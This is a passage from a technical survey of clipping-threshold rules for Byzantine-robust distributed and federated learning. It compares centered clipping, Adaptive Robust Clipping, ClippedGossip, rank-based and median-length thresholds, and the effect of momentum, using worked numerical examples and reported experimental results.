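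The problem is worst with few workers. Suppose each honest message has a 1% chance of being 10ρ away from the reference point and otherwise equals it, so that its expected squared distance is ρ². With nine honest workers, about 9% of rounds contain at least one distant message, and the mean squared distance in those rounds is at least 11ρ². With 1,000 honest workers, the mean squared distance usually differs from ρ² by no more than about a third.

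The extra computation is modest for a single clipping step. The server calculates each message's distance from the reference point once and reuses it at every level, and workers compute no additional gradients. The server must still form one output per level in every round and compare the outputs in pairs, which takes 21 comparisons for seven levels. If it repeats the clipping step, it must do so separately for each level. Jain and colleagues prove their result for a single estimate and leave gradient descent as an open problem, so a guarantee for a whole training run needs a separate argument.

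### A hard limit on honest messages

Dorfman and colleagues assume that every honest gradient lies within a distance R of the true gradient. If the server knows R, selection is unnecessary. Under their rule, the median-filtered mean, the server looks for a message that has more than half of all messages within a set distance of it, then averages all messages within twice that distance of it. If it finds no such message, it returns the zero vector.

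The rule doesn't need δ. Let "close" mean within 2R. Any two honest messages are close, so a suitable centre exists whenever honest workers are the majority. Whichever centre the server picks, at least one honest message is within 2R of it. All other honest messages are therefore within 4R of the centre, so the server never discards an honest message. A Byzantine message that survives is also within 4R of the centre and at most 8R from the honest average, so the error is at most 8δR, and it is zero when no worker misbehaves.

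In their analysis, Dorfman and colleagues use a wider distance that also depends on the number of workers and rounds. With 25 workers and 10,000 rounds, the distance is 24R for single gradients instead of 4R. For averages of N gradients, it shrinks in proportion to 1/√N and falls below 4R once N exceeds about 37.

Such a limit is a strong assumption, since even Gaussian noise has none. The rule also fails if R is so small that no message has a majority close to it, because the server then returns zero and the parameters stop moving. With clipping, the parameters still move when the threshold is too small, though more slowly and with some bias.

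### Experiments with a wrong corruption level

In *Robust High-Dimensional Mean Estimation With Low Data Size, an Empirical Study*, Anderson and Phillips (2025) tested how much it matters to assume the wrong corrupted fraction when there are few data points relative to the number of dimensions. Their default was 500 points in 500 dimensions. They corrupted 20% of the points and varied the assumed fraction from 1% to 46%, on four combinations of Gaussian data and corruption. They did not test centered clipping.

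Most estimators gave nearly the same error at every assumed fraction of outliers. Two of them find outliers by testing whether the points vary more in some direction than clean data would. Eigenvalue filtering removes points that lie far out in that direction, and the assumed fraction only slightly loosens the cutoff. Quantum entropy scoring ranks points by how unusual they are across all directions and removes half the assumed fraction in each pass. If the assumed fraction is low, it removes fewer points per pass but makes more passes, until the remaining points satisfy the test. A version that stops early lost accuracy when the assumed fraction was too low.

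Estimators that use the assumed fraction more directly were more sensitive to it. Projected gradient descent, which searches for point weights that give a small weighted variance, did worse with low guesses and about the same with high ones. On two of the four datasets, the trimmed mean and a rule that drops the points farthest from an initial estimate lost accuracy as the guess rose and ended up worse than the plain average.

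The two filters could ignore the count because their stopping test relied on the known covariance of the clean data, but they failed badly when the test's limit was wrong. The original versions used a limit suited to very large samples, which doesn't account for the extra variation that 500 points in 500 dimensions show by chance. Even when given the correct corrupted fraction, the original quantum entropy filter had an error of 20.8 and the original eigenvalue filter 13.5, compared with 2.5 for the plain average. Correcting the limit reduced the filters' errors to 1.04 and 1.07.

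Anderson and Phillips also found that underestimating the spread was more dangerous than overestimating it. When the limit is too low, even clean data fail the test, and the filter keeps removing good points. In trials with unknown covariance, they rejected one robust estimate of the spread because it was often far too low and made both filters fail. They instead used the ordinary variance of all the points. Outliers inflate this variance, but the most obvious ones can be removed first.

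Clipping can't cause this kind of runaway because it never removes a message. But a server that measures ρ on a different batch size from the one its workers use would make the same kind of mistake as the original filters, because gradients averaged over 32 examples scatter √32 ≈ 5.7 times less than gradients from single examples.

### Learning the spread

An upper bound on the spread is enough for a valid guarantee, but the guaranteed error grows in proportion to that bound. In *All-In-One Robust Estimator of the Gaussian Mean*, for instance, a method given only an upper bound σ_max on the standard deviation has an error of order σ_max(√(d/n) + √δ). A very cautious choice of σ_max therefore loses much of the accuracy that knowing the spread would provide.

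One way to get a tighter value is to assume a shape for the honest messages. *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics* (2024) notes that the interquartile range, the distance between the points that cut off the lowest and highest quarters of the data, gives a robust estimate of a Gaussian's variance. For a Gaussian this range is 1.35σ, and attackers who control 10% of the values can change it by at most about 15%. The estimate depends on the shape, however. For nine messages of 0 and one of 21 the range is zero, so the server would conclude that the 21 is a lie, even if it came from an honest worker with unusual data. (Thresholds based on the lengths of all the messages carry similar risks.)

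#### Trusted data

A server with its own clean data can compute gradients on random batches of the workers' batch size and measure how far apart the gradients are. Several methods already keep such data, but they use it to judge workers' messages, not to measure ρ. *FLTrust* (2020) assumes that the server can collect a small dataset with the same distribution as the workers' combined data, and also tests server datasets in which one class is over-represented. *Bant* (2025) notes that some earlier methods of this kind still depend on thresholds, and that their extensions to workers with different data need a representative sample from every device.

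A small trusted set can be enough to judge messages. In *On Johnson-Lindenstrauss Transforms for Byzantine-Robust Optimization* (2026), 60% of the workers were Byzantine and trained on mislabelled images. With 1,500 trusted images, the method reached 91.3% accuracy, compared with 60.9% from training on those images alone. With 100 trusted images, it reached 89.4%, compared with at most 28.7%. The method also worked under moderate shifts in the trusted set's distribution. But all workers in these tests drew their data from the same distribution, and none of the results show how well such a set would measure the spread.

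Trusted data can make the spread look too small, because batches from one pool reflect sampling noise but not the differences between workers' datasets. Suppose each gradient has noise variance σ² and the workers' true gradients lie at a mean squared distance of 4σ² from their average. The expected squared distance between two honest messages is then 10σ², but between the gradients of two trusted batches it is only 2σ². The server would set ρ, and with it the threshold, too low by a factor of about 2.2, and would clip the workers with unusual data hardest.

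The second problem is that trusted batches can miss rare gradients. If 1% of honest messages are very long and the rest are identical, 20 trusted batches contain no long message 82% of the time, so the server measures a spread of zero. Messages like these also produce the lower bound of order δρ² for every aggregation rule.

*A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator* (Lee, Kolluri and colleagues, 2025) describes further obstacles for filters with precomputed limits. The trainer may have no clean samples, and finding the right limit for each training step would require first running the training on clean data. If the trainer sets a generous limit to protect honest messages, an attacker can place vectors just below it.

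Their own filter takes the corrupted fraction δ̂ as an input instead of the spread, which is consistent with the result of Jain and colleagues that a method needs one or the other. It stops when the largest variance in any direction no longer changes from one pass to the next. The proved bound on its error is √20·(2/δ̂ + 2) times the honest standard deviation in the most variable direction. This is 116 standard deviations at δ̂ = 1/12, the highest fraction the proof allows, and about 900 at δ̂ = 0.01. The theorem therefore does not guarantee an error of order σ√δ, although the filter performed well against the ten attacks in the paper's experiments.

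#### A quiet early phase

The server could also measure the spread in the first rounds, assuming that no one attacks yet. Workers who behave honestly at first and attack later don't distort this measurement, because their early messages show the true honest spread. But the server might wrongly treat the lack of early attacks as evidence about the number of adversaries too. In the setting that Dorfman and colleagues study, an honest worker can turn Byzantine later, for instance after a software update.

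The first rounds can also be unrepresentative even without an attack. In the momentum method of Karimireddy and colleagues, each worker sends a running average of its gradients that starts from zero. If the newest gradient has a weight of 0.1, the noise in the first message has a standard deviation of 0.1σ, which later settles at 0.23σ. A server that measures only the first round therefore sets ρ 2.3 times too low. With a weight of 0.01, ρ is seven times too low.

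Attackers who expect the measurement can instead make it too high. Suppose that four of 16 workers send the same vector, 10ρ from the honest messages. The mean squared distance between the messages of two randomly chosen workers is then about 41ρ², so the server's estimate of ρ is 6.4 times too high. The attackers can exploit the loose threshold for the rest of the run. An operator who controls a few of the machines can prevent this by measuring only the messages from those machines, as long as their data are typical of the rest.

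## Computing the threshold from the messages

Most automatic rules rank the messages by length, or by distance from a reference point, and use the value at a set position as the threshold. They use a ranking because attackers can inflate an average without limit by sending very long vectors, but f attackers can take only f places in a ranking. The server then doesn't have to know the spread, but it still has to choose the position, and this choice usually depends on an assumed number of Byzantine workers.

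### Adaptive Robust Clipping

Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2024), in *The Vital Role of Gradient Clipping in Byzantine-Resilient Distributed Learning*, propose a rule of this kind called Adaptive Robust Clipping (ARC). For an assumed maximum f̂, the server calculates

k = ⌊2(f̂/n)(n − f̂)⌋,

shortens the k longest gradients to the length of the next longest, and passes all n gradients to a robust rule such as the trimmed mean. With n = 15 and f̂ = 3, the expression inside the brackets is 2 × 0.2 × 12 = 4.8, so k = 4. The server shortens the four longest gradients to the length of the fifth.

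Three Byzantine workers have little control over this threshold, which always lies between the lengths of the second-longest and fifth-longest honest gradients. If they all send very long vectors, they take the top three places, and the fifth-longest gradient overall is the second-longest honest one. If they all send very short vectors, the fifth-longest gradient overall is also the fifth-longest honest one.

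For any f̂ below half of n, k is at least f̂. At least one of the k + 1 longest gradients is then honest, so the threshold cannot exceed the length of the longest honest gradient. The server's output cannot exceed that length either, provided that the robust rule never returns a vector longer than its longest input. Without clipping, a robust rule can return a vector longer than every honest gradient. If two honest workers send (0, 1) and (1, 0) and a Byzantine worker sends (1, 1), the coordinate-wise median is (1, 1), which is 1.41 times as long as either honest vector.

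ARC is also cheap. Its main cost is computing n lengths, whereas Krum and nearest-neighbour averaging compare every pair of gradients.

### Why a fixed threshold can void a guarantee

Clipping messages at a fixed threshold C before applying a robust rule destroys the rule's (f, κ)-robustness. Allouah and colleagues prove this with an example in which all honest workers send the same vector, of length 2C. Clipping halves every honest message, and the robust rule returns the halved vector because n − f messages equal it. The honest variance is zero, so (f, κ)-robustness requires zero error, but the squared error is C².

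This error is mostly harmless in training, because the server still steps in the right direction, just not as far. Clipping does more damage when honest workers disagree. Suppose eight honest workers send −1 and four send 3. Their average is 1/3, but clipping at 1 changes it to −1/3, which reverses the step.

ARC keeps a guarantee because k is always smaller than n − f̂, so at least one honest gradient keeps its full length. If clipping shortens m honest gradients and leaves u unchanged, the squared shift in the honest average is at most m/u times the honest variance. With 15 workers and f̂ = 3, m/u is at most 4/8.

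The following example reaches that limit. Eight honest workers send 1, four honest workers send 2, and three Byzantine workers send 1. The server clips the four 2s to 1, so all 15 messages equal 1 and the output is 1. The honest average is 4/3, so the squared error is 1/9, which is half the honest variance of 2/9.

Allouah and colleagues combine this shift with the robust rule's error to prove that ARC raises the robustness coefficient from κ to at most κ + 2f/(n − 2f). Since κ is at least f/(n − 2f) for every rule, the new coefficient is at most 3κ. This bound limits the harm ARC can do in the worst case, but it doesn't show that ARC helps or rule out reversed steps. ARC can reverse the step in the example with −1 and 3, because it also shortens the four 3s to 1 if the Byzantine workers send short vectors.

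Allouah and colleagues also prove a bound for runs that start with short honest gradients. The server never steps farther than the longest honest gradient allows, so a small enough learning rate limits how much gradients can grow during a run. This lets them beat the general lower bound on the training error when the Byzantine fraction is close to 1/(2 + B²), the limit for heterogeneous data. But the lower bound goes to infinity as the fraction approaches that limit, so any method that keeps gradients from growing will beat it once the fraction is close enough. The theorem's bound on the squared gradient is more than 150 times the square of the longest honest gradient at the start, so even a server that never updated the model would satisfy it.

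### Experiments with Adaptive Robust Clipping

The experimental evidence for ARC is much stronger than the theory. Allouah and colleagues trained image classifiers with and without it, under five attacks. In one, Byzantine workers send the honest average with its sign reversed; in another, they train on wrong labels; in a third, they copy an honest worker. In the other two, they shift the honest average, searching in every round for the shift size that moves the server's output farthest. For each attack, Allouah and colleagues record the highest accuracy reached during the run, and they report the lowest of the five.

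All runs averaged each gradient with its nearest neighbours before aggregation. On MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits, ten honest workers trained together with a varying number of attackers. The benefit of ARC depended on how unevenly the digits were spread:

| Data on honest workers | Attackers | Without clipping | With ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorted by digit, then split | 1 of 11 | about 15% | above 85% |
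| Very uneven (α = 0.1) | 1 of 11 | below 65% | just under 98% |
| Moderately uneven (α = 0.5) | 7 of 17 | below 40% | above 80% |

At α = 0.5, ARC made little difference with three attackers or fewer. On the sorted data, ARC raised accuracy to more than 85% against two attackers as well, but against three, accuracy reached only about 70% even with the better of two aggregation rules.

On CIFAR-10, with one attacker among 17 workers, accuracy rose for all four rules:

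| Rule after clipping | α = 0.2, no clipping | α = 0.2, ARC | α = 0.075, no clipping | α = 0.075, ARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trimmed mean | 51.6% | 67.8% | 40.7% | 60.5% |
| Geometric median | 41.2% | 67.0% | 16.0% | 60.0% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 43.4% | 69.4% | 13.7% | 62.7% |
| MultiKrum | 50.9% | 68.7% | 40.5% | 59.9% |

Ordinary training without attackers reached 76.5% accuracy at α = 0.2 and 70% at α = 0.075, so ARC recovered more than half of the lost accuracy in every case. The paper also reports that the largest gains on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, came with uneven data and many attackers.

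These gains came from shortening very few gradients. With one attacker among 17 workers, k is 1, so the server shortens only the longest gradient, to the length of the second longest.

Allouah and colleagues also compared ARC with fixed thresholds of 0.02, 0.2, 2 and 20 on MNIST with 15 workers. With three attackers and α = 0.1, a threshold of 2 was the best of the four. With four attackers, accuracy at that threshold fell below 50%. With three attackers and the sorted data, a threshold of 2 gave 25% accuracy, compared with 75% for ARC, and a threshold of 20 did better than 2. A threshold of 2 worked best against reversed gradients but failed completely against wrong labels. At α = 1, ARC, no clipping, and thresholds of 2 and 20 all performed about equally well.

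The likely reason is that attacks make honest gradients longer when workers have different data, so a threshold that was high enough at the start begins to clip honest messages. ARC's threshold rose whenever the honest average grew, and fell as training converged. However, the fixed thresholds tested were a factor of ten apart, so an intermediate value might have worked in more settings.

Two other features of the experiments favour ARC. The paper reports the best accuracy reached during each run, which leaves out any later collapse, and a server without reliable test data could not tell when to stop training to get that accuracy. The paper also describes no run in which f̂ differs from the true number of attackers, so the results don't show how much harm a wrong guess would do.

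ARC's advantage also depended on the starting parameters. Multiplying them by larger factors gradually reduced the advantage, and at a factor of five, accuracy was about 10% with or without ARC. Training without attackers also failed at that factor, so the failure came from the poor starting parameters rather than a weakness in ARC's defence.

### Clipping about zero and about an estimate

ARC measures each gradient's length, while centered clipping measures its distance from a current estimate. Clipping by length does not protect against a gradient that points the wrong way but has a normal length.

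Suppose that six honest workers send 9, six send 11, and three Byzantine workers send −10. With f̂ = 3, ARC sets the threshold to the length of the fifth-longest message, which is 11, so it clips nothing. The plain average would be 6, while the honest average is 10. ARC therefore relies on the robust rule applied after it. The trimmed mean drops the three −10s and three of the 11s, and returns 9.67.

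The server can instead rank the same messages by their distance from an estimate of 10. Each honest message is at distance 1 and each Byzantine message is at distance 20, so the fifth-largest distance is 1. Clipping at 1 and averaging gives 9.8 without any further rule.

The weakness of this method is that it depends on the estimate. If the estimate is 0, the threshold is the same as when clipping about zero, and the average is again 6. Clipping about zero is therefore a safe preliminary step before a robust rule, but clipping about a good estimate can make the robust rule unnecessary.

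### The adaptive radius of ClippedGossip

In a network without a server, each worker has a natural reference point in its own vector, which it knows to be honest. He, Karimireddy and Jaggi (2022), in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Learning via ClippedGossip*, have every worker clip its neighbours' vectors about its own and then take a weighted average. Worker i gives worker j the weight W_ij, its weights (including one for itself) add up to 1, and its Byzantine neighbours have a total weight of δᵢ. The proof uses the radius

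τᵢ² = (1/δᵢ) · Σ W_ij · E‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖²,

where the sum runs over honest neighbours only. This is the familiar ρ/√δ, and a worker can't calculate it without knowing which neighbours are honest.

He and colleagues suggest a different radius for practical use. The worker sorts the others by distance and selects them, nearest first, until their total weight reaches 1 − δ̂, where δ̂ is an assumed maximum for the Byzantine weight. It then sets τᵢ² to the weighted sum of their squared distances. This sum excludes distant attackers as long as their total weight is at most δ̂.

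This practical radius can be much smaller than the theoretical one because its formula has no factor of 1/δᵢ, although He and colleagues describe it as slightly smaller. If δ̂ is at least δᵢ and all weights are equal, the practical radius is at most √δᵢ times the theoretical radius. For example, if ten fully connected workers have equal weights, one is Byzantine, and all honest vectors are a distance d apart, the theoretical radius is 2.83d and the practical one is 0.89d. Each honest worker therefore shortens the difference between its vector and each honest neighbour's by 11%. If all ten workers are honest, even a worker that assumes δ̂ = 0 clips at 0.95d, whereas the theoretical radius is infinite.

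An implementation also has to count the worker itself, at distance zero, among the nearest, although the paper's description sorts only the neighbours. In the example, the nine neighbours have a total weight of exactly 0.9, so with δ̂ = 0.1 a worker that left itself out would have to include all nine. One of them is the attacker, who could then make the radius arbitrarily large.

The proof doesn't cover the practical radius, and the experimental support is limited. The adaptive radius worked well against three attacks in a test with two groups of five honest workers, joined by one link, and an attacker in each group. But fixed radii from 0.1 to 10 gave similar results in the same test, so it provides little evidence of how much the adaptive choice matters.

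A worker's own vector can be a good reference point even when most of its neighbours are Byzantine. In another experiment, He and colleagues placed five honest workers in a ring and connected 11 attackers to it, which left one honest worker with three Byzantine neighbours and two honest ones. Clipping at 0.1 withstood the attack, while the trimmed mean and the geometric median failed. However, all five honest workers had similar data, so a worker could do well while learning little from its neighbours.

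### Clipping twice the assumed number

*Byzantine-Robust Gossip* (Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx, 2024) replaces this radius with a ranking. Each worker lowers its threshold until it clips exactly twice as many neighbours as are Byzantine. If the number of Byzantine neighbours is unknown, the worker uses an assumed maximum f̂, and the convergence theorem still holds with f̂ in place of the true number. If 2f̂ exceeds the number of neighbours, the threshold is zero and the worker ignores them all.

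The factor of two comes from not knowing which messages are honest. The ideal threshold clips as many honest messages as there are Byzantine workers, but a worker can only count the total number of clipped messages. If it clips 2f̂ messages and at most f̂ of them are Byzantine, then at least f̂ are honest. All 2f̂ are honest when the Byzantine messages are short enough to avoid clipping.

This uncertainty at most doubles the bound on the squared error. Suppose the rule clips c honest messages, at distances r₁ to r_c from the reference point. Clipping removes at most (r₁ + … + r_c) − cτ from the honest sum, and the Byzantine workers add at most f̂τ. Since c ≥ f̂, the total error in the sum is at most r₁ + … + r_c. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the squared error is at most c times the sum of squared honest distances. Since c ≤ 2f̂, this factor is at most 2f̂, compared with f̂ for the ideal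 threshold.

Gaucher and colleagues prove the same factors in their later *Unified Breakdown Analysis*. ClippedGossip's theoretical radius has a factor of 4 there, as does dropping the f̂ most distant messages instead of clipping. For a fully connected network, their theorems cover a Byzantine fraction of up to one ninth with a factor of 4, one fifth with a factor of 2 and one third with the ideal threshold. No method can withstand more than a third in this setting, where attackers can send different vectors to different neighbours. Whether a practical rule can match the ideal factor is an open question.

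In experiments on MNIST, Gaucher and colleagues also attacked the network by pushing its two most weakly connected parts in opposite directions. This disrupted ClippedGossip with its adaptive radius more than older attacks did, while the rule based on twice the number of adversaries stayed highly resilient.

A server can use the same rule with centered clipping. Let V² be the honest messages' mean squared distance from the reference point. If the server divides the sum by n, the squared error is at most 2δ̂V², apart from the small error caused by Byzantine vectors displacing honest ones. When the server knows both the spread and the exact count, the formula with the tighter inequality gives a bound of δρ². Not knowing the spread therefore at most doubles the bound if f̂ is exact and V² is about ρ².

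A low guess is more dangerous when the threshold is set by rank than when it comes from the formula ρ/√δ̂. With f̂ = 3 and 15 workers, the threshold is the sixth-largest distance. Five attackers can raise it no higher than the largest honest distance, but six can fill the top six places and raise it as high as they like. The rule thus tolerates an underestimate only while the true number of attackers is less than twice the guess. ARC's threshold with f̂ = 3 fails at five attackers, and the robust rule applied after it may fail at four.

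A high guess f̂ slows agreement even without an attack. With 16 fully connected honest workers, plain averaging reaches agreement in one round. Under the 2024 theorem, each round multiplies the workers' disagreement by at most 0.5 if f̂ = 1 and by at most 0.87 if f̂ = 3. If f̂ = 4, the theorem no longer guarantees that disagreement shrinks.

Gaucher and colleagues also analyse one common threshold for the whole network. When nobody attacks, this leaves the honest average unchanged, because two neighbours clip their difference equally and the two changes cancel. But the workers have to coordinate the threshold, and their values may never agree. Suppose one honest worker holds 1 and all the others hold 0. If attackers control more links than that worker has, and all send 0, a threshold that clips as many links as the attackers control has to be zero, so the worker with 1 never moves. The guarantee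 also has strict conditions. When the honest workers are fully connected and there are many parameters, it requires more than 32 honest workers if each has two Byzantine neighbours, and more than 500 if each has five.

### The median of message lengths

A server can avoid choosing f̂ by clipping at the median message length. Byzantine workers can't push the median above the longest honest length as long as they send fewer than half of the messages. If they send 20%, they can move the median only between the 37.5th and 62.5th percentiles of the honest lengths. If they send 40%, the range widens to between the 17th and 83rd percentiles.

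The server can take the median length over several past rounds instead of the current one. This helps when only a few workers take part in each round. If the server picks five of 100 workers at random and 20 are Byzantine, attackers form a majority in about 5% of rounds and could set that round's median. Over 20 rounds, the chance that they send at least half of the 100 recorded lengths is negligible. The server has to record lengths before clipping. If it records clipped lengths, no entry can exceed the threshold in use, so the threshold can't rise when honest gradients grow.

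The median rule implicitly uses an assumed maximum number of adversaries, even though nobody sets one. With 15 workers, ARC clips 1, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 and 7 gradients as the assumed maximum f̂ rises from 1 to 7. Clipping seven of 15 gradients is the same as clipping at the median, so the median rule is equivalent to ARC set for the largest possible minority of adversaries.

When nobody attacks, the server therefore shortens nearly half of the honest messages in a typical round. If eight honest workers send 1 and seven send 2, it clips all the 2s to 1 and returns 1 instead of the mean, 1.47. The squared error is 7/8 of the honest variance, which is the lower bound for any rule robust to seven Byzantine workers out of 15. Clipping adds much less error if honest gradients have similar lengths. The MNIST model in the ARC experiments has 431,080 parameters, and if each had independent Gaussian noise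 of equal variance, the lengths would vary by only about 0.1%. Real gradient noise is less regular, and workers with unusual data may send much longer gradients than the rest.

#### How attackers can raise the median gradually

Once a message is longer than the median, making it even longer doesn't change the median. But attackers can raise the median indirectly by steering the model to a point where honest gradients are longer. The higher threshold then lets them move the model further in the next round.

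For example, suppose the model has one parameter w, four honest workers have the loss (w − h)²/2 and four have (w + h)²/2. The average honest loss is lowest at w = 0, where every honest gradient has length h. Two attackers always send large negative gradients, which push w upwards. The gradients w + h become the longer honest ones, and the median of all ten lengths is w + h. The server's average is

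[4(w − h) + 4(w + h) − 2(w + h)]/10 = 0.6w − 0.2h,

so training settles at w = h/3, and the threshold has grown by a third. With four attackers and three honest workers of each kind, it settles at w = 2h and the threshold triples. The attackers never need to send anything longer than the current threshold, so a search for unusually long messages would not find them.

In this example the growth stops because the honest workers remain a majority and their pull on w increases with w. On losses that curve upwards less steadily, the rule itself doesn't limit the growth. A fixed cap on the median would limit the damage, but the server would again need an estimate of how large honest gradients can become.

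### Testing claims that a rule needs no count

Allouah and colleagues state that ARC needs no tuning beyond the usual f/n and removes the dependence on data heterogeneity and on the Byzantine regime. ARC does adapt to the heterogeneity and the spread, but not to the number of attackers, because f̂ determines k and the robust rule applied afterward usually needs f̂ as well. The paper's claim that ARC has no downside holds for the experiments with similar data, but not for the worst case, in which κ can triple.

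Some rules have no parameter for the number of adversaries but still make an assumption about it, which a simple test can reveal. The test takes 0 as the reference point and gives the rule n messages, of which m equal some large z and the rest equal 0. The largest m for which the output stays at 0 is the size of the largest group of outlying messages the rule ignores, even if they all come from honest workers with unusual data.

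With 15 workers, the median rule ignores a group of up to seven. If the assumed number of adversaries is f̂ = 3, ClippedGossip's adaptive radius ignores a group of up to three, ARC ignores up to four, and the rule that clips twice the assumed number ignores up to five. The plain average does not ignore any workers. A rule can also follow the group when z is small and ignore it when z is large, but such a rule contains a value for the spread.

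Users can also avoid estimating f by setting the rule of Wang and colleagues for the case where nearly half of the workers are adversarial, but this still assumes a maximum number of adversaries.

The table compares the automatic rules and also lists the radius from ClippedGossip's proof. V² is the mean squared distance from the honest messages to the reference point.

| Rule | Quantity computed | What must still be assumed | Guarantee |
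|---|---|---|---|
| ARC (Allouah and colleagues) | Length of the (k + 1)th-longest gradient | f̂, and a robust rule to follow | Coefficient of at most κ + 2f̂/(n − 2f̂) |
| ClippedGossip, radius in the proof (He and colleagues) | Honest neighbours' weighted squared distances, divided by δᵢ | Which neighbours are honest | Factor of 4; up to 1/9 Byzantine in a full network |
| ClippedGossip, adaptive radius (He and colleagues) | Weighted squared distances of the nearest workers, up to weight 1 − δ̂ | δ̂ | None proved |
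| Twice the assumed number (Gaucher and colleagues) | The 2f̂-th largest distance from the reference point | f̂, and a good reference point | Factor of 2; up to 1/5 Byzantine in a full network; about 2δ̂V² with a server |
| Median length | Median of current or past lengths | An honest majority among the recorded messages | Threshold no greater than the longest recorded honest length |

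## Keeping a threshold right over a whole training run

A clipping threshold can keep the error small in every round and still let attackers spoil the model, because they can push in the same direction each time while the noise in honest gradients cancels out. Workers can counter this by sending running averages of their gradients. Averaging brings the honest messages closer together, so the threshold has to shrink too. If only some workers take part in each round, the number of Byzantine messages also varies, and they occasionally outnumber the honest ones.

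### How small biases add up

Suppose 100 workers send gradients with standard deviation σ, so the noise in their average is about 0.1σ. One attacker sends a vector 2σ from the honest average, in the same direction every round, which shifts the result by 0.02σ each time. The threshold for one Byzantine worker in 100 is 10ρ, or about 14σ, so clipping does not change the attacker's vector. The shift in a single round is a fifth of the noise. On a flat stretch of the loss, however, the total shift grows in proportion to the number of rounds t, while the accumulated noise grows in proportion to √t. The two are equal after 25 rounds, and after 2,500 rounds the attacker has moved the model ten times as far as the noise has.

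On a loss that curves upwards, the drift eventually stops. With the loss μw²/2, the parameter settles at w = b/μ under a constant bias b, where the loss is b²/(2μ) above its minimum. A rule with a squared error of order δσ² in every round can therefore leave an excess loss of order δσ²/μ, however long training lasts.

Karimireddy and colleagues prove that this error is unavoidable for any method whose result stays the same when workers swap identities between rounds. Such methods include every rule that uses only the current round's messages. The proof again compares two situations that the server cannot distinguish.

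This example compares two situations with 400 workers and δ = 0.1. In the first, everyone is honest, and each gradient is μx − 7.7σ with probability 1/60 and μx otherwise. About seven workers per round send the unusual value, and the loss is lowest at x = 0.13σ/μ. In the second, honest workers always send μx, the loss is lowest at x = 0, and some of the 40 Byzantine workers send μx − 7.7σ. With probability at least one half, each of the first 8,100 rounds in the first situation has at most 40 unusual gradients, so the attackers can imitate it in all of these rounds. An output halfway between the two minima has an excess loss of δσ²/(48μ) in both situations.

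Over 100 rounds, the server receives the same 670 or so unusual gradients in both situations, but from different workers. If all 400 workers are honest, each sends one or two. If 40 are Byzantine and divide the unusual gradients evenly among themselves, each of the 40 sends about 17 and the other workers send none. A server that keeps a record for each worker can soon distinguish the two situations.

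Such a record is useful only if the same workers stay Byzantine. If a different group can misbehave in each round, the lower bound applies to every method. Karimireddy and colleagues suggest registering all participants in advance, so that attackers cannot return under new names.

Tracking workers' past messages does not remove the need to limit their influence in each round. The same paper tests Safeguard, which removes workers based on their past messages, with four Byzantine workers out of ten. The attackers sent random vectors with a standard deviation of 10⁸. Safeguard removes a worker only from the next round onwards, so the first of these vectors reached the model, and training did not recover. Centered clipping with τ = 100 withstood the same attack.

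### Momentum narrows the spread

With worker momentum, each worker sends

m_t = (1 − β)g_t + βm_{t−1},

where g_t is its newest gradient and β, between 0 and 1, is the weight on the past. Independent noise in successive gradients partly cancels. In the long run the variance of a message falls from σ² to σ²(1 − β)/(1 + β), or about a nineteenth of σ² when β = 0.9. A bias that attackers repeat in every round does not cancel. To stay hidden among the honest messages they have to reduce it along with the noise, and the error of order δρ² falls nineteenfold too.

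A threshold chosen for plain gradients is then too loose. Karimireddy and colleagues multiply τ by 1 − β, explaining that it should be proportional to the variance of the messages. But their own theorem makes τ proportional to ρ, which follows the standard deviation. The matching factor is √((1 − β)/(1 + β)), and it shrinks more slowly:

| β | Honest spread, relative to no momentum | Factor 1 − β | Resulting τ, relative to the formula |
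|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.23 | 0.1 | 0.44 |
| 0.95 | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.31 |
| 0.99 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.14 |

Multiplying a carefully measured threshold by 1 − β makes it seven times too small at β = 0.99. The paper's default of τ = 100 does not come from a measured spread, and if it is far too large for plain gradients, the extra reduction may help.

The factor 1 − β converts thresholds exactly between two ways of writing momentum, m_t = (1 − β)g_t + βm_{t−1} and m_t = g_t + βm_{t−1}. Much software uses the second form, which makes every message 1/(1 − β) times as long. A threshold of 100 in that form equals 10 in the first form when β = 0.9, and 1 when β = 0.99. Karimireddy and colleagues therefore leave τ unchanged when they use the second form. Copying a threshold without checking its form can cause a hundredfold error.

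The spread also changes during the run. Messages that start from zero scatter too little at first, but in the version that Karimireddy and colleagues analyse, the first message is a whole gradient, and they bound the squared spread in round t by

ρ² ≤ 2σ²[(1 − β) + β^(t−1)].

At β = 0.99, noise from the first gradient outweighs all later noise for about 265 rounds. A threshold set for the final spread would be 14 times too small in the first round.

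Momentum does not reduce disagreement that comes from workers having different data. Suppose the workers' true gradients lie at a mean squared distance of σ² from their average, and that their gradient noise also has variance σ². Momentum with β = 0.9 then only reduces the spread to 0.73 of its former value, so multiplying τ by 0.1 would make it about seven times too small and would mostly harm workers with unusual data.

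### Longer runs need more momentum

With momentum, Karimireddy and colleagues obtain an error bound of order √((σ²/T)(1/n + δ)) over T rounds. This bound goes to zero as T grows, whereas memoryless rules keep a fixed error, because the theorem sets 1 − β in proportion to 1/√T. The spread then shrinks as T^(−1/4), so a run 16 times as long needs a threshold about half as large.

Suppose 4 of 100 workers are Byzantine, and the noise variance, the smoothness constant L and the initial excess loss all equal 1. If the rule's squared error is at most 4δρ², as in the simple two-term derivation, the theorem gives a momentum of β = 0.957 over 10,000 rounds and 0.989 over 160,000. Replacing the 4 with the proved constant of 4,000 raises β to 0.99 over 10,000 rounds, so this loose constant increases the momentum as well as the threshold.

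In experiments on CIFAR-10 with 25 workers, every robust rule, including centered clipping, lost considerable accuracy without momentum when attackers sent small, coordinated messages. With momentum, centered clipping came very close to the accuracy of training without attackers. But more momentum is not always better in practice. *A Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Nesterov's Momentum* compares eight values of the momentum coefficient β, from 0.5 to 0.999, on MNIST at a fixed learning rate. Values up to 0.7 slowed training, and 0.95 did best under every attack.

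The server can also apply momentum itself. Suppose each message is 1 − β times a fresh gradient plus β times the previous aggregate, which is the same for every worker. The distances between messages are then multiplied by exactly 1 − β, and τ should be too. But this only scales down the noise in each worker's gradient and doesn't average it over time, and how far an attacker can deviate without standing out shrinks no faster than the fresh gradients' influence on the model. The workers also remain interchangeable, so the lower bound of order δσ²/μ still applies.

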